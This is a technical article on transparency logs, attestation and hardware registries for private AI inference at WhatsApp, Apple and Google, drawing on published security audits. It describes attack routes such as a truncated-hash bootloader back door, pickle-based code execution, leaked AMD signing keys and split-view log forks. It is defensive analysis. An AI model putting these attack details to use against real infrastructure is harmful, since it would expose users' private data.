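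Meta decides which images go on the revocation list. Revocation therefore protects Alice from an intruder or a rogue employee who runs a withdrawn image, but not from Meta choosing to leave a bad image off the list. Auditors can read the list, so they could at least notice the omission.

Expiry would also fail if someone could resubmit an old digest and get a signature with the current date. Meta says Cloudflare ensures that submitted artifacts are unique. Cloudflare describes a similar check in its audits of another WhatsApp log, which records users' encryption keys. There it confirms that epochs are consecutive and each digest is unique. To prevent resubmission, the rule for artifacts would have to reject a digest that had been submitted before. Meta would then need another way to keep using a model whose signature was about to expire.

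### Why a node needs a trusted clock

The orchestrator has to check whether a predictor's signatures have expired, so it needs the current date. A virtual machine normally gets the time from its host, but a TEE is supposed to protect against the host.

Suppose Cloudflare signed a predictor image on March 1, the signature expired on March 22, and researchers have since found a serious flaw in the image. In June, an attacker who controls the host machines starts a predictor with this image and sets the orchestrator's clock to March 10. The orchestrator calculates that the signature is nine days old and accepts it. Revocation doesn't help, because the attacker can also supply the March 10 revocation list, which looks current by the same false clock. The orchestrator then sends Alice's messages to the flawed node.

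Meta uses two sources of time to prevent this. The first is inside the node, where AMD's processor provides a counter of elapsed time, called Secure TSC, that the host can't influence. A counter alone doesn't give the date, so when the node boots it also gets a timestamp through Network Time Security, a protocol that lets it confirm the timestamp came from a genuine time server. The node then adds the elapsed time to that timestamp.

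The second source is Alice's phone, which includes its own time in each request. The orchestrator uses the later of the two:

*t* = max(*t*node, *t*phone).

An attacker would have to set back both clocks to make an expired signature look valid. If either clock runs fast, the orchestrator may refuse a good predictor. Alice then gets no summary, but nobody sees her messages.

Meta applies the same principle, which it calls the "most restrictive policy", to the processors' firmware. The phone and the orchestrator each have a minimum acceptable version, and the orchestrator enforces the higher one. It also accepts signatures only from logging keys that both it and the phone trust. An orchestrator with outdated rules therefore can't weaken the requirements of an up-to-date phone.

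### Proofs from an unmonitored test log

Many of these checks were missing or incomplete when Hess and colleagues examined the system in February 2025, before its launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review, with access to the source code and running machines. They reported 28 findings, eight of high severity. After reviewing Meta's fixes in April and May, they classed 16 findings as resolved, four as partially resolved and eight as unresolved. Trail of Bits notes that the unresolved findings were all low or informational in severity.

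The most serious problem with the log checks was finding 20, which the reviewers rated high. Cloudflare maintained test logs for Meta as well as the production log, and phones and nodes could not tell their entries apart because they verified Cloudflare's signature but ignored the namespace. A Meta engineer could therefore have put a malicious image in a test log, which had few access controls and no monitoring. Every phone would have accepted a node running that image, so the engineer could then have directed users' requests to it.

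The attack resembles the one on a Rekor client that doesn't check who signed an entry. In both cases, clients accept entries that auditors don't read. The fleet-wide claim is still true if *L* includes the test logs, but it no longer protects users, because nobody examines those logs.

Ignoring the namespace also allowed one kind of node to be substituted for another. WhatsApp used a separate node, the *output guard*, to check whether summaries met Meta's standards. An attacker could have diverted a request meant for the output guard to a summarization node, and the orchestrator would have accepted that node. The messages would have stayed inside protected hardware, but the summary might have gone unchecked.

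In the appendix on fixes, Hess and colleagues class finding 20 as resolved, because clients now have a list of trusted namespaces and reject proofs from any other namespace. But at that point a client still couldn't require a particular type of node for a particular request, so an attacker could have swapped one trusted type for another. Bakos Lang and colleagues also reported a risk of confusion between types. The 2026 design appears to close this gap with separate policies for each service.

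### A digest that left out file names

Finding 19 concerned the digest itself. A private artifact, such as a set of prompts, is a folder of files. Meta computed its digest by hashing the contents of each file, joining the hashes in alphabetical order of the file names, and hashing the result:

digest = H(H(*c*1) ‖ H(*c*2) ‖ …),

where *c*1 is the contents of the first file, *c*2 the contents of the second, and so on. The names affect only the order. Anyone who renames the files without changing their order gets the same digest.

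Hess and colleagues give an example with two prompts, one for summarizing long conversations and one for short ones.

| Contents | File name in the first folder | File name in the second folder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for long conversations | *summarize_long_conversations.json* | *ignored.json* |
| Prompt for short conversations | *summarize_short_conversations.json* | *summarize_long_conversations.json* |

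Both folders have the same digest, so one signature from Cloudflare covers both. But a node that loads the second folder will use the short-conversation prompt on long conversations.

Mixing up two prompts would do little harm, but the same trick could hide malicious code. A malicious engineer could add an apparently unused file to a folder of model weights, and reviewers might pay little attention to it. When the node starts, the engineer could supply a copy of the folder with the file names shifted, so that the node loads the extra file as a model. At the time of the review, the nodes stored models in Python's pickle format, which can run code as it loads, so code in the extra file could have taken over the node.

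Meta has since switched to software that doesn't load models from pickle files, which blocks that route. When the fix review ended, the digest still omitted the file names. Hess and colleagues rate finding 19 as low severity and list it as unresolved in the appendix, although their executive summary counts it as resolved. Meta replied that private artifacts can't introduce unmeasured code, and that its code reviews and access controls make the attack harder.

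The reviewers recommend packing the folder into a single archive that preserves the file names, then hashing the archive. They also suggest including the artifact's purpose in the digest and having the node check it before loading the files. Prefixes in a Merkle tree solve a similar problem.

### Signatures that never expired

Before the reviews, clients ignored the time on Cloudflare's signature (finding 21). This allowed a rollback attack, in which an attacker could run a flawed image and present its original signature, however old.

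The two firms disagreed about the severity of this gap. Hess and colleagues rated it informational, their lowest level. Bakos Lang and colleagues, who spent 115 person-days on their review, rated it medium and listed it among the three most notable of their 21 findings. The higher rating seems more reasonable. An attacker would need control of a host machine to exploit the gap, but the system is supposed to protect users from that kind of attacker.

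Both firms classify the problem as fixed. Signatures now expire after a period that depends on the type of artifact. Hess and colleagues encourage Meta to shorten these periods where possible and suggest 24 hours as a long-term goal, with Meta republishing every artifact daily. As a quicker fix, they had proposed building a minimum version number into the app. That would protect users only once they installed the update, whereas a signature expires on every phone at the same time.

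Separate expiry dates still allow some bad combinations. A container with a known flaw might have a week left on its signature when Meta releases a new base image, and a node could run the two together. Hess and colleagues suggested a *security version number* to prevent this when they reviewed Meta's plans for containers. Each base image would carry a number and would not load any container with a lower one. By raising the number, Meta could exclude all older containers from new base images without revoking each one.

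### A failed check that did not stop the service

Finding 23 was a mistake in how the node started up. One program checked the private artifacts against Cloudflare's signatures, and another ran the main service. The configuration put the check first but did not make the service depend on the result. Meta's engineers had written a setting to add that dependency, but the tool that built the image ignored it.

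Hess and colleagues tested this by altering an artifact so that it no longer matched its expected digest. The checking program printed an error and failed, but the main service started anyway. A node could therefore have handled messages with a model or prompt that Meta had never logged. Alice's phone could not have detected the problem, because the base image was genuine and the phone relied on it to check the rest.

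The reviewers rated this finding low and now class it as resolved. Meta added the missing dependency, and testing showed that the main service no longer starts if the check fails.

### What a client must check

A client of any service that uses a transparency log has to verify the proof that an entry is in the log. It also has to confirm that the log is the one auditors read, that the entry describes the kind of artifact the client will rely on, that the entry is recent enough, and that nobody has revoked it. If any check fails, or the evidence for it is missing, the client must refuse to send data. A node that forwards data to other nodes must make the same checks and refuse in the same cases.

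Other systems can meet these requirements in different ways. In a shared log such as Rekor, the signer's identity serves much the same purpose as the namespace, and the freshness check that Tinfoil is testing would act as an expiry date.

Ordinary use won't reveal a missing check, because honest nodes work whether or not the client performs it. Trail of Bits concludes that *negative testing* (supplying bad inputs and confirming that the system rejects them) could have caught many of the problems in Private Processing. For WhatsApp's client, the bad inputs could include an entry from a test log, a predictor's image in place of an orchestrator's, an expired signature, a revoked image, and an attestation with no revocation list. In each case, the client should close the connection before sending any messages.

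## Which machines belong to the fleet

A release log lists acceptable software, but any compatible processor can run that software, including one the operator has never owned. Suppose an attacker buys a server with a suitable AMD chip, sets it up in a garage, and starts one of WhatsApp's logged images on it. The chip is genuine, so it has valid AMD certificates, and the image's measurement is in *L*. If the attacker can divert Alice's connection to this server, a client that checks only the software will accept it, and the attacker can tamper with the hardware undisturbed.

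An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key doesn't need the chip, because any computer can then forge a report with a logged measurement. In either case, an auditor will find nothing wrong in the release log. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which studies this gap, points out that standard attestation doesn't let users check who hosts a service, so they can't judge how well the hardware is protected.

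### A leaked key from any chip

WhatsApp had this problem before its launch. Hess and colleagues reported in finding 10, rated high severity, that the client checked that an AMD chip had signed the attestation but not which chip. Keys from compromised AMD processors were freely available online, and AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. In the reviewers' example, Meta engineers use one of these keys to set up a server that poses as a node, then read the messages that clients send it, without having to break into a real node.

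AMD's design limits the damage from some leaks. Each chip derives its signing key from a secret inside it and the versions of its firmware:

signing key = *f*(chip secret, firmware versions).

A firmware update therefore gives the chip a new key, and clients can refuse the old one by requiring recent firmware. However, Hess and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the security processor's bootloader may also obtain the keys for all future versions. Requiring newer firmware doesn't exclude such a chip, so clients have to reject it regardless of its firmware version.

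### Certifying each host

One solution is to build a list of permitted processors into the app. Hess and colleagues mention this option, but every new server would require an app update, which is also the drawback of built-in reference values. In appendix C of their report, they recommend that Meta run its own certificate authority for servers.

1. Meta inspects a new server and issues it a *host certificate* that contains the processor's ID.
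2. The server uses the matching private key to sign the certificate for each connection.
3. The client checks that the chain of certificates leads to a Meta root key built into the app.
4. It also checks that the ID in the host certificate equals the ID in AMD's certificate for the key that signed the attestation.

Checking the chip ID in the attestation report isn't enough, because someone with a stolen signing key can write any ID there, but only AMD can sign a certificate that links the key to a different chip.

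With these checks, a leaked key from a stranger's processor no longer works. But Meta's authority could still certify the server in the garage, by mistake or at the request of a dishonest employee. Hess and colleagues therefore recommend that Meta submit every host certificate to a public transparency log. This *hardware log* would have an entry for each machine the operator admits to the fleet.

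The certificates are only as reliable as the inspections behind them. The reviewers suggest keeping servers in locked enclosures, having security staff watch the installation, and applying tamper-evident seals whose serial numbers only those staff know. Each server would keep its private key in memory, and a switch would cut the power if anyone opened the enclosure, erasing the key. Meta would investigate before issuing another. Host certificates could last 24 hours and connection certificates one hour, which would limit how long a thief could use a stolen key.

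Hess and colleagues also advise against using the VLEK, a signing key that AMD can supply to a company's processors in place of the chip-specific keys. An insider could tamper with one unlogged processor, extract the VLEK from it, and use the key to sign false reports. A hardware log therefore works only if each attestation identifies a particular chip.

### WhatsApp's authorized host identities

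Meta adopted part of this advice. Its log identifies authorized hosts by digests of the AMD certificates for the signing keys that Private Processing uses. These digests have their own namespace, *prod.pc.vcek_cert*. According to Meta, a node loads its AMD certificate only after verifying Cloudflare's signature on the digest, and it includes the certificate in the evidence it sends to clients.

Someone with a leaked key can run any software and skip the node's check, so the client has to make the check too. The client's policy presumably requires a logged host identity, although Meta does not list this as a separate check. The client would also have to confirm that the logged certificate belongs to the key that signed the report. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a legitimate machine's log entry and present it with a report from another chip.

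The log makes abuse of leaked AMD keys easy to find, because a researcher who knows which keys have leaked can look for them among Meta's entries. The search should compare processor IDs as well as digests, because a reissued certificate for the same chip may have a different digest. Comparing processor IDs requires the certificates themselves, which eligible researchers can access.

A dishonest employee could instead enroll a processor with no known history. Meta enrolls servers on a *trust-on-first-use* basis, recording each processor's identity when it first joins and watching for unexpected changes. This can catch someone who replaces the processor later, but not someone who tampered with it before it joined. Hess and colleagues rate finding 10 as only partially resolved because the process doesn't fully establish where a processor came from or whether it is intact. Meta considers the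 log sufficient protection for now and plans stronger verification of its hosts. The reviewers' judgment is more persuasive, because a log entry shows only that Meta submitted a certificate, not that anyone inspected the machine.

### How Apple admits a node

Apple says it inventories the components of each Private Cloud Compute node at the factory and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing the server and activating its tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams cross-check data from independent sources while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues the node a certificate for keys rooted in the unique ID of its Secure Enclave. Alice's device checks this certificate.

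Apple has a record of each machine from before it was shipped, which Meta's enrollment process, as Hess and colleagues describe it, does not provide. An attacker who added a component in transit would have to get it past inspectors who could compare the server with its factory record. Apple says it aims to make hardware attacks at scale prohibitively expensive and likely to be discovered. It relies on target diffusion to limit the harm from smaller attacks that get through.

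Apple's 2024 announcement describes a public log for software but not for node certificates. If Apple issued an extra certificate to a machine that had skipped inspection, the public would have no record of it. Outsiders rely on Apple's teams and the observer to prevent this. WhatsApp's users have a public record of admissions to the fleet, but less evidence about each machine's condition than Apple's users have.

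### The ledger of Google Cloud hardware

Apple doesn't own the servers in Google's data centers, so it tracks them in the append-only ledger mentioned earlier. According to Apple, the ledger covers all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, so it may include GPUs and security chips as well as the main processors. Including GPUs would matter because a tampered GPU could expose a prompt even if the main processor were sound.

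Apple does not specify who can read the ledger, what an entry contains, or whether Alice's device consults it. If devices refuse hardware that isn't in the ledger, the ledger limits where user data can go. If they don't, a machine without an entry could handle requests, and the ledger would serve mainly as an inventory for later investigations. If only Apple can read the ledger, it can help Apple check on Google and the suppliers, but outsiders can't use it to check on Apple.

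Apple also requires at least two independent vendors to vouch for the most sensitive components, as noted earlier. Each vendor supplies a *root of trust*, a component such as a security chip that the verifier relies on without further proof. Apple does not name the pairs, but Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Titan helps ensure the integrity of the boot process and that Intel's TDX isolates the virtual machine. If the pair were Intel and Google, the rule would be

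accept the node only if Intel's evidence is valid ∧ Google's evidence is valid.

In finding 10, by contrast, one leaked AMD key was enough. If an attacker had an independent 1% chance of defeating each root, the chance of defeating both would be 0.01%. The real chance is probably higher, because someone who steals a server has both chips and can work on them together. Google also makes Titan and runs the machines, so a dishonest Google would have to defeat only Intel's root.

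The three arrangements differ in what they record and what clients check.

| Fleet | Evidence for admitting a machine | Record of admissions | Client's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Identity recorded on first use | Digests in Cloudflare's log | Implied by the policy, not listed separately |
| Apple's own nodes | Factory images, seals, and inspection on arrival | No public log in the 2024 announcement | A valid node certificate |
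| Apple's nodes at Google | At least two roots of trust for sensitive components | Append-only ledger, readers not specified | Approved software; use of the ledger not specified |

### A limit on the fleet's size and a trace of each admission

Let *H* be the set of processors in a public hardware log, and suppose that

every client releases data only to a node whose measurement is in *L* and whose processor is in *H*.

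Then every node that received data from those clients used a logged processor's key to attest that it was running logged software. The number of processors in *H* is a public upper bound on how many processor identities the fleet could have used. Clients refuse unlisted machines, so the operator can't add a machine to the fleet without listing it, which leaves a record.

The bound applies to processor identities, not nodes. One processor may host several virtual machines, and a thief with the key of a listed processor could run a hundred imitation nodes that all count as one. The number of log entries can also exceed the number of processors. Because AMD's signing keys change with the firmware, 10,000 processors that each receive four updates would have 50,000 entries in a log like Meta's. An auditor needs the processor IDs to see that those entries belong to only 10,000 processors.

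Old entries loosen the bound further. If the operator replaces 2,000 processors a year, *H* will contain 16,000 after three years, even though only 10,000 are in use. Expiry and revocation can keep the number of processors that clients accept closer to the number in use. Without them, a buyer of discarded servers could attest with a processor that clients still trust. Meta could use its revocation list to withdraw a processor as well as a software image.

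An outsider with a leaked key can't get it into the log without the operator's help, so the client's check stops the attack. An insider who can submit entries may succeed, but leaves evidence.

That evidence is harder to interpret than an entry for software, because a researcher can download a suspicious image and take it apart but can't do the same with a processor. The entry for the server in the garage would look like any other. To recognize it, an auditor would need an independent inventory, such as purchase records or a count of the machines in the data center. Hess and colleagues similarly say that outsiders can't validate the certificates in WhatsApp's log, but that the log could support automated inventory checks by Meta or outside auditors.

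### Condition, location and users

Even an accurate hardware log doesn't show whether someone has tampered with a machine since its inspection. Seals, switches and short-lived certificates address this problem, but they help a client only if opening the server prevents it from getting a new certificate.

An entry also doesn't show where a machine is. A processor keeps the same ID if someone moves it out of a guarded data center. The registry that Flashbots described can confirm that a processor belongs to Google, but not that it is still in Google's building. *Proof of Cloud* proposes binding a virtual machine's attestation to its data center. The scheme uses a TPM, a security chip that records measurements of the host, and seals a signing key so that it works only when those measurements have the expected values. It assumes that the data center's owner is neutral and has too much to lose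 from a physical attack. That assumption is more plausible when an AI company rents servers from a cloud provider than when it owns the data center, because a company that owned the building and wanted to read users' data would be vouching for itself.

A hardware log also doesn't record which users reached which machines, so it would look the same whether a compromised server handled random requests or all of Alice's. Alice may be able to check for herself, because WhatsApp's optional reports include the AMD certificate chain for the nodes that processed her data. She could compare those certificates with a list of compromised processors, but she would learn of a match only after the node had handled her messages.

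### What a list of machines gives away

A public list of machines reveals the fleet's size and growth, and how quickly the operator replaces hardware. If entries include firmware versions, attackers can also use the list to find unpatched machines, as they could with a log of attestations. A supplier with delivery records might be able to match IDs to particular data centers.

Some of this information may leak without a log. WhatsApp's nodes send their AMD certificates to clients, so anyone who connects repeatedly can collect processor IDs. If 1,000 connections reach random members of a fleet of 10,000 processors, the expected number of pairs that reach the same processor is

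(1,000 × 999 / 2) / 10,000 ≈ 50.

An observer who saw about 50 matching pairs could estimate that the fleet has 10,000 machines. Regional routing would distort the estimate and limits on each user's requests would slow the work, but an outsider could still learn the fleet's rough size.

Logging digests reduces the disclosure. Someone who reads only the digests of WhatsApp's certificates can count entries and see when they appeared, but can't tell which entries belong to the same processor, which a researcher who receives the certificates can do. An operator could also disguise its fleet's size by adding entries for machines that don't exist, but every false entry would raise the upper bound and make the log less useful to an auditor.

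## Who reads the log and what they can find

Alice's client checks only that an image is in the log. *Monitors*, the parties that read the whole log, are responsible for finding out whether the image should be there.

### The monitor's tasks

A monitor has five tasks, in this order.

1. Fetch every entry. In a shared log such as Rekor, this means every entry under the service's identity.
2. Confirm that the log is append-only, using consistency proofs. WhatsApp's log can't supply these, so a monitor there has to keep its own copy and compare it with the current list.
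3. Match each entry to a released image, by computing the image's measurement and comparing it with the entry.
4. Examine the image for anything that could expose user data.
5. Raise an alarm that someone acts on.

Software can do most of the first three tasks, but the fourth takes skilled people. The fifth depends on others, because a monitor can't make Alice's phone refuse an image, but the operator can, by revoking the image or updating the app. If the operator is the culprit, the monitor has to turn to the press, regulators or users. Witnesses, which a later section covers, check a log's history and not its content.

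An operator can check its own entries more easily than an outsider can, because it knows which images it approved. Any other entry under its name points to a stolen key, a hijacked workflow or a mistake. NVIDIA scans Rekor for such entries. An outsider has no list of approved images, and a malicious image from a dishonest operator carries the same valid signature as a good one, so the outsider has to judge each image by its contents. Comparing entries with the approved list also won't reveal bad code that a rogue employee slipped into an approved release, because the operator expects that entry.

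### From a bare hash to a reproducible build

How much an outsider can learn depends on what the operator releases. Each row of this table adds to the releases in the rows above.

| What outsiders get | What they can establish | What remains open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | When the operator logged something, and whether a file they see later is the same one | What the file does | WhatsApp's models and prompts |
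| Binary image | How the program behaves, by running it and taking it apart | Whether they have missed a subtle back door | Apple's node software |
| Source code | How the program is supposed to work | Whether the image came from that source | Tinfoil in early 2025 |
| Reproducible build | That the image came from the source | Whether the source is safe | Tinfoil's virtual machine image now, by its own account |

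Even a bare hash commits the operator to one file. If an auditor asks for the image behind an entry, the operator can't substitute a clean one, but it can refuse to hand anything over or say the file is lost. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest that the log accept an entry only if the operator has put the build files in escrow, outside its own control.

Apple's public images include unencrypted copies of the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's firmware. Researchers can run, modify and debug the software. Apple publishes source code only for selected components, under a limited-use license. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with any privileges the attacker chooses, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged network position.

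The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that without a reproducible build, nobody outside Apple can confirm that a node runs the published source. That is correct, but a researcher can still match the binary to the log and study the binary. Studying a binary is slower than reading source code, and the researcher is more likely to miss something.

Meta is more selective, releasing images to "eligible researchers". Its bug bounty page describes access as by invitation only, with "vetted testing artifacts" and rewards of up to $300,000. Anyone can ask Cloudflare for the latest log entries and their submission times, but people Meta hasn't admitted can examine only hashes. Meta therefore helps decide who can look for evidence against it.

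The amount of code matters too. Tinfoil wrote in 2025 that its enclave code filled a handful of files and would fit in a standard language model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. A WhatsApp node contains a Linux operating system, so its reviewers have much more to read.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that transparency measures such as open-source firmware and outside audits require investment with unclear returns, which may discourage companies from adopting them.

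### A back door in the bootloader

Trail of Bits' high-severity finding 18 shows how little a binary image may reveal. When Hess and colleagues reviewed WhatsApp's system in February 2025, outsiders could not rebuild its images, and Meta's engineers could not trace every part of an image to its source. Someone at Meta had compiled the bootloader by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from an internal storage folder. The reviewers describe how a developer with access to that folder could exploit this.

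1. The developer replaces the bootloader. The genuine one compares all 32 bytes of certain hashes before starting the operating system, but the altered one compares only the first four.
2. The developer includes the change in a routine update. Meta approves the new measurement and logs it.
3. Tests find nothing wrong, because the altered bootloader accepts every genuine file.
4. The developer writes a malicious start-up filesystem and keeps varying it until the first four bytes of its hash match those of the genuine one.
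5. The developer starts a node with the malicious filesystem. The attestation shows the logged measurement, and the developer controls the node.

Four bytes have 2³² possible values, so the search in step 4 takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which is easy for a modern computer. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is impossible in practice.

The log would record the altered image, but a monitor would have to notice a tiny change in one program. Hess and colleagues judged the system by a standard they call "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code in an image if someone is likely to find it eventually. They concluded that this kind of change was "highly unlikely to ever be discovered", even by Meta's other security engineers.

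Meta has since automated its builds. Every binary in an image now either comes from version-controlled source code or matches a recorded checksum. Meta also replaced the bootloader with one adapted from Google's open-source Project Oak, and rebuilt its model-running nodes around vLLM, an open-source program. These changes make a secret substitution inside Meta much harder. But the images were still not fully reproducible when the fix review ended, so Hess and colleagues classed the finding as partially resolved. In its October 2026 paper, Meta says researchers will be able to inspect the images and run them in conditions close to production. That access is useful, but it doesn't let them confirm which source code an image came from.

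### Weights and prompts

For language models and system prompts, Meta logs digests but does not release the files. According to Hess and colleagues, security reviewers examine the files under contract and a nondisclosure agreement. A company has reason to keep its models private, since anyone who obtained the weights could copy the model.

Meta says these private artifacts contain no code or executables. This reduces the danger but does not remove it, because weights and prompts influence the model's output, and some of that output, such as web search queries, leaves the protected fleet. A prompt with an instruction to include people's names in search queries could leak private details without any change to the code. Meta describes safeguards for these queries, but an outsider who has only a hash of the prompt can't read its instructions.

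Contracted reviewers can find serious problems and publish them, as Hess and colleagues did. But Meta hired those reviewers, and they examined the system at one point in time, so their review does not cover models Meta installs later.

### An image that retires before anyone can examine it

Outsiders may also receive an image too late. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of logging it, or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Meta makes images accessible as part of its release process but delays those that contain a security fix another company disclosed to it in confidence. It says these embargoes typically last up to 90 days but can be longer.

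The delay is meant to protect companies that have not yet installed the fix, because an attacker who compares the repaired image with the previous one may be able to work out the flaw and use it against them. But the delay also applies to everything else in the image.

Suppose an operator logs a malicious image but doesn't publish it until 90 days later, and clients accept the image for three weeks, as they do with WhatsApp's base images.

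| Day | What happens | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator logs the image and sends Alice's requests to it | A hash |
| 21 | The entry expires and clients refuse the image | A hash |
| 90 | The operator publishes the image | The image |
| 120 | An auditor finds the back door after a month's work | Evidence of the attack |

The operator can read Alice's conversations for up to 21 days. Outsiders can't start work until 69 days after the image has retired, and they find the back door 99 days after. An auditor can stop such an attack while it is still going on only if

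publication delay + examination time < time that clients accept the image.

In this example, immediate publication would not be enough, because examining the image takes a month and it expires after three weeks. Expiry limits how long the image can do harm, but also makes it more likely that the image will be gone before anyone has examined it. If the operator released an image every week and withheld each one for 90 days, about 13 images would be unpublished at any time, including every image that clients currently accepted.

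This is a worst case, since Apple's images may appear sooner and Meta's delay applies only to images with embargoed fixes. However, a malicious insider could wait for such a release and add the back door to it. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta commit to a maximum delay. If an embargo prevents timely release, they want Meta to hire an independent reviewer to examine the changes and publicly attest to the results. Both recommendations are sensible because Meta gives 90 days as the typical period, not a limit.

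### Google's Private AI Compute

Google gave outsiders less when it launched a similar service in November 2025. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the service, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for features such as those on Pixel phones. At launch, Google offered an outside audit and a public ledger of digests. Google says it publishes the digest of each server application before it handles any traffic.

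NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the audit. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) list 11 findings, none rated above medium. They conclude that the design protects users well against a malicious employee, but not against Google acting as an organization.

Google's own systems, not Alice's phone, check the server's attestation and decide whether its software is acceptable. The phone carries a public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore uses the private key only for a server that has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs in Google's data centers. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the attestation. In the reviewers' example, Google makes Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server that copies user data. The phone would accept that server even if the modified program were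 missing from the ledger. The fleet-wide claim needs a rule that clients enforce, but here users rely on Google to enforce it.

Monitoring was also at an early stage. An auditor needed access to Google's internal systems, so only Google and the auditors it admitted could check whether anyone had compromised the components. Anderson and colleagues found several gaps in the instructions for auditors:

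- The instructions did not explain how to confirm that a signing key was genuine, so the check would have passed with an attacker's key.
- The sample data skipped the check that Rekor contained the entry.
- A verification tool repeated whatever text it received, and the reviewers used this to make it display a fake identifier as valid. Google says that it has fixed the tool.
- It was not clear whether the log covered all the configuration files that affect security.

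Google said the audit method was still in development. It promised to let experts inspect attestation evidence from the client and the server, make more code and binaries available, and add the service to its bug bounty program. Google gave no dates, and it is unclear how much of this it has delivered. In June 2026, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla announced a Google Cloud platform built to meet Apple's transparency goals, but it serves Apple's Private Cloud Compute, not Google's own service.

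### Does later detection deter?

The main objection to relying on monitors is that they detect attacks but do not prevent them. Meta accepts this limit in its design. According to *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), an attempt to weaken the system's confidentiality must either make the system "fail closed", so that it receives no data, or become publicly discoverable. In the second case, the attack may succeed before anyone discovers it.

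Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues reply that reviewing everything in advance would not prevent every attack either, because reviewers still find critical flaws in software many years after its release. They rely instead on permanent evidence to deter attackers.

Whether it does depends on the attacker's incentives. Let *g* be what an attacker gains, *c* what they lose if someone exposes them, and *p* the probability of exposure. The log deters an attacker who weighs these only if

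*p* · *c* > *g*.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that outsiders get the image, a 50% chance that someone then examines it, and a 25% chance that the examiner recognizes the back door. Exposure requires all three, so its probability *p* is 10%, and the attacker's loss from exposure must be more than ten times the gain to deter the attack. If nobody examines images, *p* is zero however good the cryptography is.

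A lasting record helps because auditors can try again with better tools. If they have an independent 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance over ten years is about 65%. But they can only try again if someone has kept the image, which is another reason for escrow.

The deterrence argument is strongest for a large company with a reputation to protect. It is weaker for an employee who uses a colleague's stolen account, because the evidence will point to the colleague, and it does not apply to honest mistakes. A government that compels a company to spy on a user may not care about the company's reputation, although the company could object that the order would leave a public trace.

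### Evidence of monitoring

Certificate Transparency offers the best evidence that logs can catch misconduct. In 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued it. After further failures, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues say that browsers have removed authorities, and that the threat of removal has been effective at making authorities follow the industry's rules.

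That deterrent works partly because browser makers can punish a certificate authority without its consent. Apple and Meta write both the service and the client, so no separate company can make Alice's phone stop trusting their nodes. A penalty would have to come from regulators, courts or users who leave.

Some outsiders examine the software of AI fleets. The researcher who exploited the boot flaw in Private Cloud Compute worked in Apple's research environment, and Dittmar and colleagues found differences between Apple's design and the deployed service. These cases show that releasing software and tools helps outsiders find problems, but the problems were flaws in authorized software, not log entries that should never have been there.

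There is less evidence that people routinely watch the logs themselves. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, which describes a log of operating system images for Pixel phones, says users can skip the consistency proof because third parties continually check it. Those checks would catch a deleted entry but not a malicious image. For WhatsApp, Hess and colleagues called for public, automated tools to collect, verify and archive the logged artifacts.

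There appears to be no publicly known case of a log exposing a malicious or unauthorized image in an AI serving fleet. Either there have been no such images or nobody has found them. An operator could test its monitors by logging a harmless entry with no matching image and timing how long an outsider takes to ask about it.

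## Split views and gossip between readers

A monitor can examine only the log it receives. In a *split view*, a log's operator shows different histories to different readers, so the monitor may be checking one history while Alice's client relies on another. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018) call this a partitioning attack in *Gossiping in CT* and point out that, in the extreme case, each client might see a different log.

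### A fork at entry 101

Suppose a release log has 100 entries, and Alice's phone, Bob's phone and an auditor have all saved its checkpoint. The operator prepares two versions of the log. In the public version, entry 101 is a security patch with leaf hash *p*. In Alice's version, entry 101 is an image that copies her conversations, with leaf hash *b*.

A tree of 101 entries divides into blocks of 64, 32, 4 and 1, so the root of either version is

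root(*x*) = H(0x01 ‖ *h*1–64 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ *h*65–96 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ *h*97–100 ‖ *x*))),

where *x* is *p* in the public log and *b* in Alice's. The operator signs both roots.

As in the earlier five-entry example, every proof succeeds. The inclusion proof for entry 101 has the same three hashes in both logs: *h*97–100, *h*65–96 and *h*1–64. Combining them with *b* gives the root in Alice's checkpoint, while using *p* instead gives the root in everyone else's. The consistency proof from the old checkpoint needs only those three hashes plus *x*.

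But the operator can never bring Alice back to the public log. Suppose the public log grows to 102 entries and her phone asks for proof that this log extends the one she saw. The proof must include the hash of entry 101, which her phone uses both to rebuild the root it saved and to compute the new one. No single hash works for both, because rebuilding the saved root requires *b* and computing the new root requires *p*. Publishing the malicious image later, as entry 102, would not help, because the two logs would still differ at entry 101.

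The operator therefore has to keep a private log for Alice, copy every new release into it, and sign a second checkpoint each time. It also has to prevent anyone from comparing her checkpoints with those of other readers. Two signed checkpoints with the same size and different roots prove misconduct by themselves. If the sizes differ, a reader can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot supply.

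This burden exists only if clients save the checkpoints they see. If Alice loses her saved checkpoint when she buys a new phone or reinstalls the app, the operator can quietly return her to the public log. An operator can move a client that saves no checkpoints back and forth between logs at will.

### Frozen views

In a *frozen view*, the operator shows a reader an old version of the real log. If entry 101 warned that release 100 had a serious flaw, an operator could hold Alice's phone at entry 100 so that it kept accepting the flawed release. If the operator later showed her phone the current log, the consistency proof would succeed because the old version was genuine.

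An operator can also freeze the auditor's view of the log. It shows Alice's phone a log with the malicious image at entry 101, but keeps the auditor's copy at entry 100 until the attack is over. The auditor eventually sees the entry, but too late to protect her.

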